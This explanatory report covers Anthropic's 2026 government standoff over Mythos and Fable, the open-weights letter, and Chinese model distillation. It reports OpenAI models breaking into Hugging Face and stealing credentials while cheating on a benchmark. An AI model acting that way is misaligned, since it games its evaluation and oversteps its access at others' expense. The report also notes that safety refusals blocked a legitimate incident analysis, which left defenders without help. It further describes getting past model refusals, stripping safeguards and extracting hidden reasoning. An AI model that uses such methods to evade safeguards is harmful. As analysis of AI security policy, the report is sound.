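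Other evidence makes a plan to punish the company less likely. The warning came from an investor in Anthropic, and officials sought the NSA's opinion before acting. They first asked for a voluntary withdrawal, and they lifted the controls after 18 days. The government also restricted OpenAI's GPT-5.6, though more mildly, with a request before the launch rather than an order. But OpenAI agreed, and by then it had seen what happened when Anthropic did not. "Companies will not screw with the White House," one person told Axios.

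Another explanation is that the government suspected a Chinese group had gained access to Mythos. Albergotti reported this from a single unnamed source and could not establish which group it was or how it got in. Anthropic said the White House never mentioned Chinese access in their conversations. Lutnick's letter warned that foreign militaries could obtain the models, but that warning is not evidence that it had happened. It would also be surprising for officials with firm evidence to settle for a better classifier and some promises.

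The most likely explanation is that officials were genuinely alarmed and also distrusted Anthropic. Amazon's report and the NSA's opinion explain the alarm. The distrust, which the Pentagon dispute had probably deepened, helps explain why they did not give Amodei the extra time he asked for.

### What Anthropic gave up

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, and the two sides then talked almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for an approved list of users, including more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. Fable remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that Lutnick had kept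 the right to change the list "at any time".

The model with fewer safeguards came back first because the government trusted the people who would use it. Project Glasswing was based on the same reasoning, but now the government had to approve the users.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable returned the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters, who saw his letter, reported that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. DW reported that Anthropic also promised to look actively for security risks and deal with them. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

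Anthropic set out its side of the settlement in *Redeploying Fable 5*:

- **A new classifier.** It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. It also interrupts more harmless requests during ordinary programming.
- **Earlier access.** Government evaluators will get more time with important new models and their safeguards before release, along with help from Anthropic's staff.
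- **Information.** Anthropic will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and show them its threat reports before publishing them.
- **Research.** It will provide staff and computing power for joint work on AI security.
- **Common standards.** It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

The most immediate drawback was the classifier. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the supposed flaw, and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She was too pessimistic about blocking the technique, but right that doing so would get in the way of useful work. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's own AI testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If they said this of the old ones, it is hard to see why the model had to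 come off the market while Anthropic built the new ones.

Anthropic gave up less with the other commitments. For nearly two years it had let the government test its models before release, and it said that the list combined existing work with new proposals. It also wanted a common scale for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined it in drafting one. Under the draft, a jailbreak's severity depends on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on the first criterion, which was the basis of Anthropic's main argument on 12 June.

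Anthropic's larger concession was to sell its best models partly on the government's terms, since Lutnick could restore the controls if the company broke a promise. The law firm Spencer Fane called the outcome a *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set by statute that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". It objected that this order met none of those conditions. Critics soon contrasted that objection with what the company argued about open weights in July.

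Anthropic kept gated access after the dispute and made it more systematic. Since 6 October, security teams have been able to apply for one of three tiers of access to its most capable models. Teams that qualify face fewer blocking classifiers. The members of Project Glasswing are moving into a tier called Specialized Access.

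## Why did Anthropic not sign the open-weights letter?

In his reply of 27 July, Amodei accepted most of the letter's claims about the economic value of open models, and he opposed the bans its signatories wanted to prevent. He disagreed with them about safety, which best explains why he did not sign, although OpenAI signed despite sharing some of his worries.

### What prompted the letter

Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* noted that it scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable models. American companies were already using Chinese open models to save money, and they could now do so with less loss of quality.

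Kimi K3 also revived restrictions that the Trump administration had considered and dropped in 2025. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese labs to its Entity List, which requires American companies to get a licence before supplying the firms on it. Officials had also discussed a public warning about Chinese labs, supply-chain rules aimed at their open models, and an executive order that would make American companies liable for breaches if they hosted such models. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked all four. By July 2026 some of those colleagues had left, and the security hawks had become more vocal.

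The argument was about Chinese models, most of which are open. An expert told the Council on Foreign Relations that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open weights as a category. On the day of the letter, Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the administration was backing open models while accusing Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology. The signatories still had a practical reason to worry, because American open models were weaker and a ban on Chinese ones would have taken away the best open models American companies could get.

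A break-in at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models and datasets, gave supporters of open weights a timely example. Over a weekend in July, an autonomous AI agent used a malicious dataset to run code on the company's servers, stole credentials and spread through several internal systems. To find out what the agent had done, Hugging Face needed to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company then ran GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), on its own machines. Hugging Face wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

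OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models had carried out the attack. *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) pointed out that a Chinese model had helped defend an American company against an attack by an American model. Anthropic's part came out only after the letter, when Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the models that had "refused a large part of that work" were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

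### Who signed, and what they stood to gain

The *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* letter had 25 signatories on 24 July, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, Hugging Face and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Jensen Huang promoted it in his first post on X (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). Microsoft seems to have done much of the organising, since *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) credits it with shepherding the letter. OpenAI and Google added their names over the weekend. The total reached 235 by 2 August and passed 270 the next day.

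Accounts differ on whether Elon Musk's companies signed. The Next Web reported that SpaceX had signed over the same weekend. Axios' *Big Tech lines up behind open models* (2026) named only Google and OpenAI as late signers, and listed SpaceXAI as a founding member of the Open Secure AI Alliance, a separate group that Nvidia launched on 27 July. Microsoft's page for the letter lists SpaceX but not xAI. SpaceX owns xAI, so its signature presumably covers the lab. If so, Anthropic was the only one of the five American frontier labs that had not signed.

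Axios noted that how a company makes money helps predict its position on open weights. Nvidia sells chips to people who run models, no matter who developed the models. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that many customers would use to run open models. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups, which can build products on open models without paying a frontier lab for every request. DoorDash, the food delivery company, also signed, and on 31 July two House committees wrote to it about its use of Chinese models. These interests don't make the signatories wrong, but they do make the number of signatories a poor measure of the argument's strength.

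OpenAI and Google had less obvious reasons to sign, because they sell mostly closed models and cheap open ones could push down their prices. But the letter required nothing of them, and signing it spared them the criticism that Anthropic received that Monday. Signing did not mean that they had stopped worrying about open models. OpenAI had warned Washington about strong Chinese ones before the letter appeared, according to Lichtenberg. On 17 August its president, Greg Brockman, expressed a concern much like Amodei's when he warned about open models with hacking skills at or near the state of the art, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts.

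### What Amodei accepted and disputed

The signatories made five main arguments for open weights. Amodei's post, which Anthropic published on 27 July, accepts the three economic ones almost entirely.

| | The signatories' argument | Amodei's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Startups, universities and public bodies can build on advanced models without training their own or paying frontier prices | Agrees, and calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" |
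| Competition | More companies can develop and adapt models, which lowers costs and spurs innovation | Agrees, "at least for some use cases" |
| Customer control | Organisations can keep their data, adapt a model to their needs and avoid dependence on one supplier | Agrees |
| Defence | Attackers use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability | Doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers |
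| Safety through scrutiny | Many outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards | Doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop |

Amodei's version of the two safety claims is stronger than what the signatories wrote. They said that openness "may be one of the most important paths" to safety, which is a much weaker claim than "necessarily". They also said that defenders need capable models, but not that defenders would gain more than attackers. Read literally, both sides could therefore be right. But the signatories used these points to argue against restrictions, and that argument requires the safety benefits of openness to outweigh its harms.

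Amodei's argument about bans was close to the signatories' own. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than America's and use them to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Banning American companies from using the models such a government publishes would not prevent this, because the government could train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. He also fears that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. A ban on business use would not help with that either, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

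Many people in Silicon Valley did not believe that Anthropic opposed bans. An unnamed source close to the administration had told Axios that every three to five months, leading AI labs or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open models. That helps explain why people distrusted a denial from a leading closed lab. It does not contradict Amodei's statement that Anthropic had never asked for a ban, because Axios did not report which labs the source meant.

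The larger practical difference was over safety testing. Amodei wanted governments to require it for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. The signatories opposed "premature restrictions on open models", though they accepted protections against demonstrated harms. The same test could restrict open models more than closed ones. If a closed model is good at designing weapons, its developer can add filters and still sell access. The developer of an open model cannot rely on filters, because users can remove them, and might have to keep the weights private. Amodei did not say what should happen to an open model that failed. His proposal would leave most open models alone, but it could effectively ban the most capable ones, so a company that wanted to publish such models had good reason to dislike it.

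### Does openness help with safeguards?

Open models are easier to study, and some safety research, including part of the work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), requires access to the weights. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI also says that open models enable collaboration and give users a version that no supplier can change or withdraw.

Safeguards are much harder to maintain once a model's weights are published. The filters, monitoring and bans that protect a closed model depend on controlling access to it. After publication, the main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, which someone with the weights can often reverse easily. According to the House report of 20 November, stripping the safeguards from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars of computing.

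Testers have rarely needed to go that far. When UK AISI tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, it occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again a few times. UK AISI and CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, also tested Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported on 23 July, the day before the letter, that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to write exploits, the programs that take advantage of software flaws, or from attacking simulated networks.

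These results reflect how little protection the Chinese labs had added more than the limits of what developers can do. A developer can try to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that a user who removes the model's refusals can get less of that material from it. Amodei mentioned promising research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on modular training, another way to make open models safer. UK AISI thinks that combining several methods could meaningfully reduce the risk, though none guarantees safety.

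The signatories had a stronger case when they wrote that closed models are not inherently safe. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark, even though no outside user had obtained their weights. A developer that controls a model's weights can still make mistakes, though it is able to correct them.

Amodei has the stronger argument on the narrow question. Scrutiny can help the developer build a better safeguard into the next version, but it cannot repair the copies that people have already downloaded. Open-source software has a similar problem with users who never install updates, but most of those users want to be secure. Someone who downloads a model to attack others has no reason to install a safeguard.

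### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

#### Cybersecurity

There is much more evidence about hacking than about biology. UK AISI compared open and closed models on 70 short tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. It found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months. UK AISI regards this gap as time for defenders to fix flaws using the best closed models, before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards.

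Kimi K3 was better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the best American models. One of the simulations is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so about 20 times. The tests were preliminary, and the simulated network had no active defenders.

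Those comparisons understate how useful an open model is to a criminal. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. An attacker may get more help from a weaker model that complies than from a stronger one that refuses.

The gap closed further over the summer. On 14 August Zhipu announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to strengthen the model's safeguards, because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An AI governance researcher in Beijing told Reuters' Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. In September an American frontier lab reported that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete exploits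 about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, the model Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release in April. In its foreword, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) repeated this finding without naming the lab. If the comparison is right, the partners in Project Glasswing had about five months' head start.

Both attackers and defenders have used these models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were soon discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them, while the security company Graphistry called it the first open model it would recommend for near-frontier security work. In late September and early October, someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. The House committee cites public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source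 hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This is a serious case of misuse, though a skilled attacker might have managed it with other tools.

The Hugging Face case favours the signatories, but not decisively. It shows that defenders sometimes need a model that will handle real attack code. Hugging Face also kept the stolen credentials in the log on its own machines, which it could not have done with gated access to a hosted model. But the company wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and it advised defenders to choose and vet a model they can run themselves before an attack. Closed labs can address the refusals, though not the exposure of credentials, by approving security teams in advance. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that by August both OpenAI and Anthropic required organisations to register before using their most capable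 hacking models. Registration is most useful when a company arranges it before an attack.

Open weights make the most difference to people whom the closed labs turn away. Some of them are criminals, and others are defenders whose requests resemble those of criminals. As closed labs get better at telling the two apart, the defensive case for open weights becomes weaker, though it will remain for organisations that cannot send their data elsewhere or that no lab has approved. On the evidence so far, nobody can say with confidence whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. That supports Amodei's objection to assuming the answer, but it doesn't establish his suspicion that attackers will gain more.

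#### Biology

Amodei's main example was the risk that sufficiently capable models might let someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon using widely available materials. He wrote that defending against it would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within hours and send the fix to every customer, but nobody can update human immune systems that way.

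The letter's security argument is entirely about computers and does not address this. An open model might help vaccine researchers as well as attackers, but the researchers would still be at a disadvantage because they would have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine.

It is uncertain whether any model, open or closed, can give that much help. Amodei wrote that sufficiently capable models "may" be able to, and he did not claim that Kimi K3 could. An attacker would also need laboratory skills that a model might not supply. UK AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its hacking tests. The example is a strong reason to test a model's biological abilities before publishing its weights, because a mistake would be permanent and potentially catastrophic, but it is no reason to withhold a model that passes.

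### Had Anthropic made the same argument in June?

The Next Web accused Anthropic of refusing to defend a principle it had relied on six weeks earlier. In June, Anthropic had objected that the order restricting Fable would achieve little because other models offered the same capability, and security specialists had added that the order hurt defenders. In July, the open-weights camp similarly argued that if Washington banned Chinese open models, law-abiding American companies would lose them but criminals and foreign governments would not.

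The charge assumes that Anthropic wanted the government to restrict open models as a class, or at least would not object. Amodei's post, published the same day, showed that this assumption was wrong about bans. He argued that a ban would burden legitimate businesses without stopping the people he feared. Anthropic had made nearly the same argument about Fable in June, and Amodei was now applying it to his competitors' products, although only after several days of criticism.

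The Next Web itself suggested how Anthropic could answer the rest of the charge. In June the company wanted to keep selling access to a model it controlled, not to publish its weights. Because it had that control, Anthropic could withdraw Fable within hours and add a new classifier before putting it back on sale. Moonshot can do neither for copies of Kimi K3 that other people have downloaded. Officials can correct a mistaken decision to allow a closed model but mostly cannot do so for an open one, so it is consistent to ask for more caution before an open model is released.

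This answers most of the charge, but two difficulties remain. In June, Anthropic wanted officials to judge Fable by what it could do that available models could not. By that standard, a new open model poses little threat if it can do no more than the ones people have already downloaded. Amodei did not mention this comparison in July, and a fair testing system would have to include it.

The June shutdown was also good evidence for the letter's argument about customer control. Companies that had built products on Fable lost it overnight because of a dispute they had no part in, while a company running an open model on its own machines would have kept working. Zhipu launched GLM-5.2 within days, cited the shutdown as proof that customers could not rely on American models, and saw its shares rise 33%, The Next Web reported. Nobody can withdraw an open model, which is why Amodei considers it a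 greater risk and also why some customers want one. Amodei acknowledges both points in his post, but he does not mention that his own customers had just lost access to a closed model.

### What happened to the proposed restrictions

No general ban followed. In late July, Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* said it seemed certain that the administration would add some Chinese companies to the Entity List. An official told Schwartz of The Information that the discussions about Moonshot were only preliminary (*U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*). On 5 August, Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quoted a description of the limits on Chinese models as "still being negotiated separately" from the administration's wider AI framework.

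The protest from Silicon Valley seems to have worked. The Decoder summarised a *New York Times* report that officials had discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese developers of open models. After the protest, the officials turned to making American models more competitive. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), a personal newsletter, reported that by 15 October the government had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over the copying allegations.

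The list probably would not have achieved much either. Zhipu was already on it, yet Hugging Face, an American company, could still download and use GLM-5.2. A listing can make it harder for a lab to buy American technology and can deter cautious customers, but it does not remove published weights from the internet.

Congress and the security agencies took smaller steps. Early in September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported. The same month, the NSA, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency issued an advisory that named six Chinese developers, though it was about distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

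The most detailed proposals came on 20 November from the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China. Their seven-month investigation examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They compared Chinese models to the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that spread through small American telephone networks until Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. They argued that models could be harder to remove than the equipment because companies can adapt and rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

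The chairmen also questioned how much independence open models give their users. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company would keep the weights it had already downloaded, but it might have to pay for the next version or do without it.

Even so, the chairmen did not propose a general ban. They accepted that the United States has no open model that competes on price and performance, and their 12 recommendations included an American open-weight initiative. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they also called for a standard for disclosing where a model comes from and for systematic testing of Chinese models. The strictest recommendation would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and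 from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Amodei's objection to bans has less force against this recommendation, because it aims to keep a possibly compromised model out of important American systems, and it can do that even if criminals still use the model.

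## What did Anthropic want done about distillation and chips?

On 27 July, Amodei opposed a ban on open models and wrote in Anthropic's post that the government should instead stop the sale of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, crack down on smuggling, and deter Chinese labs from distilling American models on an industrial scale. He saw chips and distillation as one problem because distillation lets a lab partly make up for chips it cannot get.

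### How distillation works

Suppose a developer has a small model that is bad at arithmetic word problems. The developer sends thousands of these problems to a much better model, the teacher, and asks it to work through each one in steps. After discarding the wrong answers, the developer trains the small model, the student, to reproduce the rest. Training adjusts the student's weights so that it becomes more likely to produce the teacher's words, which requires the teacher's text but not its weights.

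An experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026) shows how much the worked steps matter. Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, solved 0.76% of a set of school-level maths problems. Training it on questions and bare answers raised the score to 3.43%, while training it on Claude's worked solutions raised it to 53.57%. Solutions from OpenAI's and Google's models helped about as much. On a harder set, the model scored 11.25% after training on bare answers and only 16.33% after training on Claude's solutions, so good worked solutions cannot make up for all of a small model's limitations.

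Distillation is cheap because the teacher's developer has already paid for the failed experiments and the huge training runs. Fable cost $50 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, according to Fortune (2026). At that price, a 2,000-token answer costs ten cents and a million such answers cost $100,000, not counting the charge for the questions. The student's developer still needs chips to train a capable model first.

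Most distillation is uncontroversial. Frontier labs distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones for customers. Developers also learn from models that others have published. Fortune reported that the American lab Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. Reuters noted in a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, published in AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), that distillation itself is legal and that breaking those terms is not automatically a crime. Some of the work was done openly, as when researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described in a 2024 paper how they turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 bilingual examples for training an Alibaba model.

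### Anthropic's accusations

Anthropic objected to distillation that was covert, unauthorised and done on a very large scale. It does not sell Claude in China, so the labs it accused had used proxy services, which resell access through networks of fake accounts. On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Euronext, it wrote to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee on 10 June, accusing Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges in just over six weeks. By September, when Anthropic published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the number of labs it had accused had grown to seven.

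| Lab | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | What the lab sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | None | Over 151 million, May to July | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Reasoning, tool use, coding |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Reasoning, grading of answers, replies that avoid censored topics |
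| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | Coding and tool use |
| Zhipu | None | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July | Reasoning, grading, hacking skills |
| Xiaomi | None | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April | Coding sessions and training data |
| SenseTime | None | No count | Transcripts bought from data vendors |

The June count for Alibaba overlaps with the September one, so the two cannot be added together.

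Anthropic said it had traced the campaigns with high confidence from internet addresses, shared payment methods, the timing of requests and information from other companies. Some of the data attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Part of the evidence against MiniMax was that it redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

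The labs particularly wanted Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic hides. Claude returns a coded reference that Anthropic's servers can use to retrieve the full reasoning if the conversation continues. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to convert them back into the original reasoning. Moonshot had also forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days and presented the replies as Kimi's. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing surveillance footage of a single person and unknowingly sent it to an American company.

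The accusations are detailed, but the underlying logs are private and Anthropic is an injured party. The counts measure traffic rather than training examples. During one ten-day period, for instance, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already extracted. The advisory that American security agencies issued on 8 September gives the accusations some outside support. The agencies repeated the story about MiniMax's 24-hour switch, so they probably relied partly on Anthropic. But they also named StepFun, which Anthropic had not named, and described campaigns against OpenAI, Google and xAI.

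### Did Moonshot distil Fable?

The week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote on X that the company had built the model by distilling Anthropic's Fable. He accused Moonshot of using a "sophisticated internal platform" that switched between access methods to avoid detection, and of using advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, probably for training, in breach of US export rules. Kratsios published no evidence, and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3*. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), an academic analysis, found in October that Moonshot had neither confirmed nor denied using distilled data.

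China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations baseless in a statement translated in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*. It pointed to the very short time between the American and Chinese releases, and added that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

The ministry was right about the dates. Because of the June shutdown, Fable had been on sale for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, concluded in *How distillation is used today* that Fable probably had no impact as a teacher for Kimi K3.

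The agencies nevertheless repeated the charge in September, listing Fable among 18 American models that Moonshot had distilled for two generations of Kimi, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Anthropic's own report that month gives the charge little support. Anthropic wrote that the campaigns targeted Claude Opus, the weaker family of models, and that the great majority of the requests Moonshot forwarded went to Opus. The only lab it named as having targeted Fable was Zhipu, which gave up because of the safeguards. Moonshot very likely did learn from Claude, but Kratsios probably exaggerated Fable's role.

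Kimi's prose may also be evidence of distillation. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) asked leading models which lab's AI had written a text, and the models usually mistook Kimi K3's writing for Claude's. But they usually attributed the writing of Alibaba's Qwen3.8 to OpenAI, although Anthropic had accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign against Claude. Style is evidently a poor measure of how much one model learned from another.

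It is harder still to say how much of Chinese labs' progress came from distillation. The agencies called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, and an American official told Reuters it was the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also contributed. Lambert's account explains why both views are partly true. Training on a stronger model's answers is very useful when a model enters a field where American labs are far ahead, such as advanced physics. But the model then needs a long process of data filtering and trial-and-error training to come near Kimi K3's level. Distillation probably saved the Chinese labs a good deal of time and money, but it would not have been enough on its own to produce Kimi K3.

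### Why Anthropic linked distillation to chips

Amodei's argument begins with scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably with more computing power. China makes few advanced chips, so he concluded that it could not build more powerful models than America's without American hardware. Distillation weakens this limit because it takes much less computing power than training from scratch. He thought it could bring China within a few months of the United States, but not level with it.

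Anthropic had also argued in February that people were wrong to treat the rapid progress of Chinese labs as proof that chip controls had failed, since much of that progress came from American models. It also said that distillation at scale needs advanced chips, as ordinary training does, so limiting the supply restrains both.

The argument therefore depends heavily on how much distillation has contributed to Chinese labs' progress. If it has contributed a lot, the controls work better than they seem to, and enforcement against distillation would make them more effective. If Chinese labs have advanced mostly by their own efforts despite the controls, Amodei has less reason to expect either measure to hold them back for long.

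Distillation also adds less than chips do to the risk he fears most, that an authoritarian state will overtake the United States. A lab cannot easily surpass a model just by imitating it, though it could copy its way to the frontier and then go further with its own research. His claim that the operations were "backed by an authoritarian state" is less well supported. The agencies thought Beijing was probably aware of the operations, but SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) pointed out that the agencies presented no direct evidence of state direction. The government documents that Reuters reviewed encourage distillation in general but do not tell companies to distil American models.

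### Nvidia's objection

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips, took nearly the opposite view. He called open models like Kimi "excellent" and argued that shutting China out only pushes it to build its own technology. Zhipu already had a data centre running entirely on Chinese chips. The argument is that if Chinese developers keep buying from Nvidia, they stay dependent on an American supplier, and Chinese chipmakers lose revenue that would help them catch up.

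Huang would profit from the sales, as Amodei would from weaker Chinese competition. Huang's argument is strongest over the long term, since a country denied a vital product has a strong reason to learn to make it. It is weaker over the next few years, the period that most concerned Amodei. If Kratsios was right about Thailand, Moonshot went to some trouble to get access to Nvidia's chips, which suggests that Chinese chips were not yet good or plentiful enough. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost all overseas access to Nvidia's chips. Selling to China would keep Chinese customers dependent on Nvidia, but it would also give them the computing power that Amodei wanted to deny them.

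The U.S. government had already sided with Amodei on the most powerful chips. It barred sales of Nvidia's Blackwell line to Chinese companies, and officials reaffirmed that policy in May.

### Can anyone stop distillation?

Other critics doubted that enforcement would work. Tom Uren titled his July column on the Alibaba accusations *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. The newsletter Interconnect predicted that permanently ending distillation would set Chinese labs back only temporarily, and would mostly affect the independent ones, because the big technology companies have plenty of their own data.

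Anthropic's experience supports some of this pessimism. When it banned one pool of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba moved to another. SenseTime did not need accounts, because it could buy transcripts from intermediaries that had saved other people's conversations with Claude. But Zhipu gave up trying to extract hacking skills from Fable because of that model's safeguards. It then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and another American lab's best model, because its staff judged their safeguards weaker. When one company protects a model, distillers can therefore move to a competitor's, which is a good argument for the shared defences that Anthropic wanted.

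Stronger defences can also hurt honest customers. The agencies advised labs to give suspected distillers worse answers without telling them, since a warning would help them evade the measure. A large business with heavy but legitimate use could be mistaken for a distiller and unknowingly pay for worse answers.

### Was Anthropic alone?

Other AI companies also complained about distillation. In February, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek's employees had got around its access restrictions to harvest answers, according to Just Security. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to Gemini that month, Lawfare noted. Anthropic was the most persistent accuser and gave the most detail, but OpenAI had been raising the problem for longer, since early 2025.

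Even the open-weights letter overlapped with Anthropic's position on distillation. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* defended distillation as a common technique but accepted that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models raise legitimate concerns", and it called for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with them. Amodei quoted this approach with approval and said he had proposed the same measure. The White House similarly distinguished legitimate distillation from covert theft.

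They could still disagree about what counts as unlawful and how harshly to punish it. A frontier lab might like a broad rule against training on its output, while a startup that builds on other companies' models would want a narrow one. The letter leaves this open and does not mention chip exports, on which Anthropic's real opponent was Nvidia.

### The pirated books

The $1.5 billion book settlement exposed Anthropic to the charge that it was hypocritical to complain about others taking Claude's work after taking other people's work to build Claude. Gizmodo's *Trump Admin Accuses China of ‘Industrial-Scale’ Theft of AI Tech* made a similar point about the administration, which had argued that training on copyrighted material should count as fair use and so need no permission.

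The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* resolved claims that Anthropic had pirated books. Judge William Alsup had ruled in June 2025 that training Claude on books was fair use but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. The settlement received final approval in July 2026, the month of the open-weights letter. Another California judge also found for an AI company in June 2025 but warned that copying works for training would often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used Westlaw's case summaries to train a competing legal search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use remains open, according to The Rio Times (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*.

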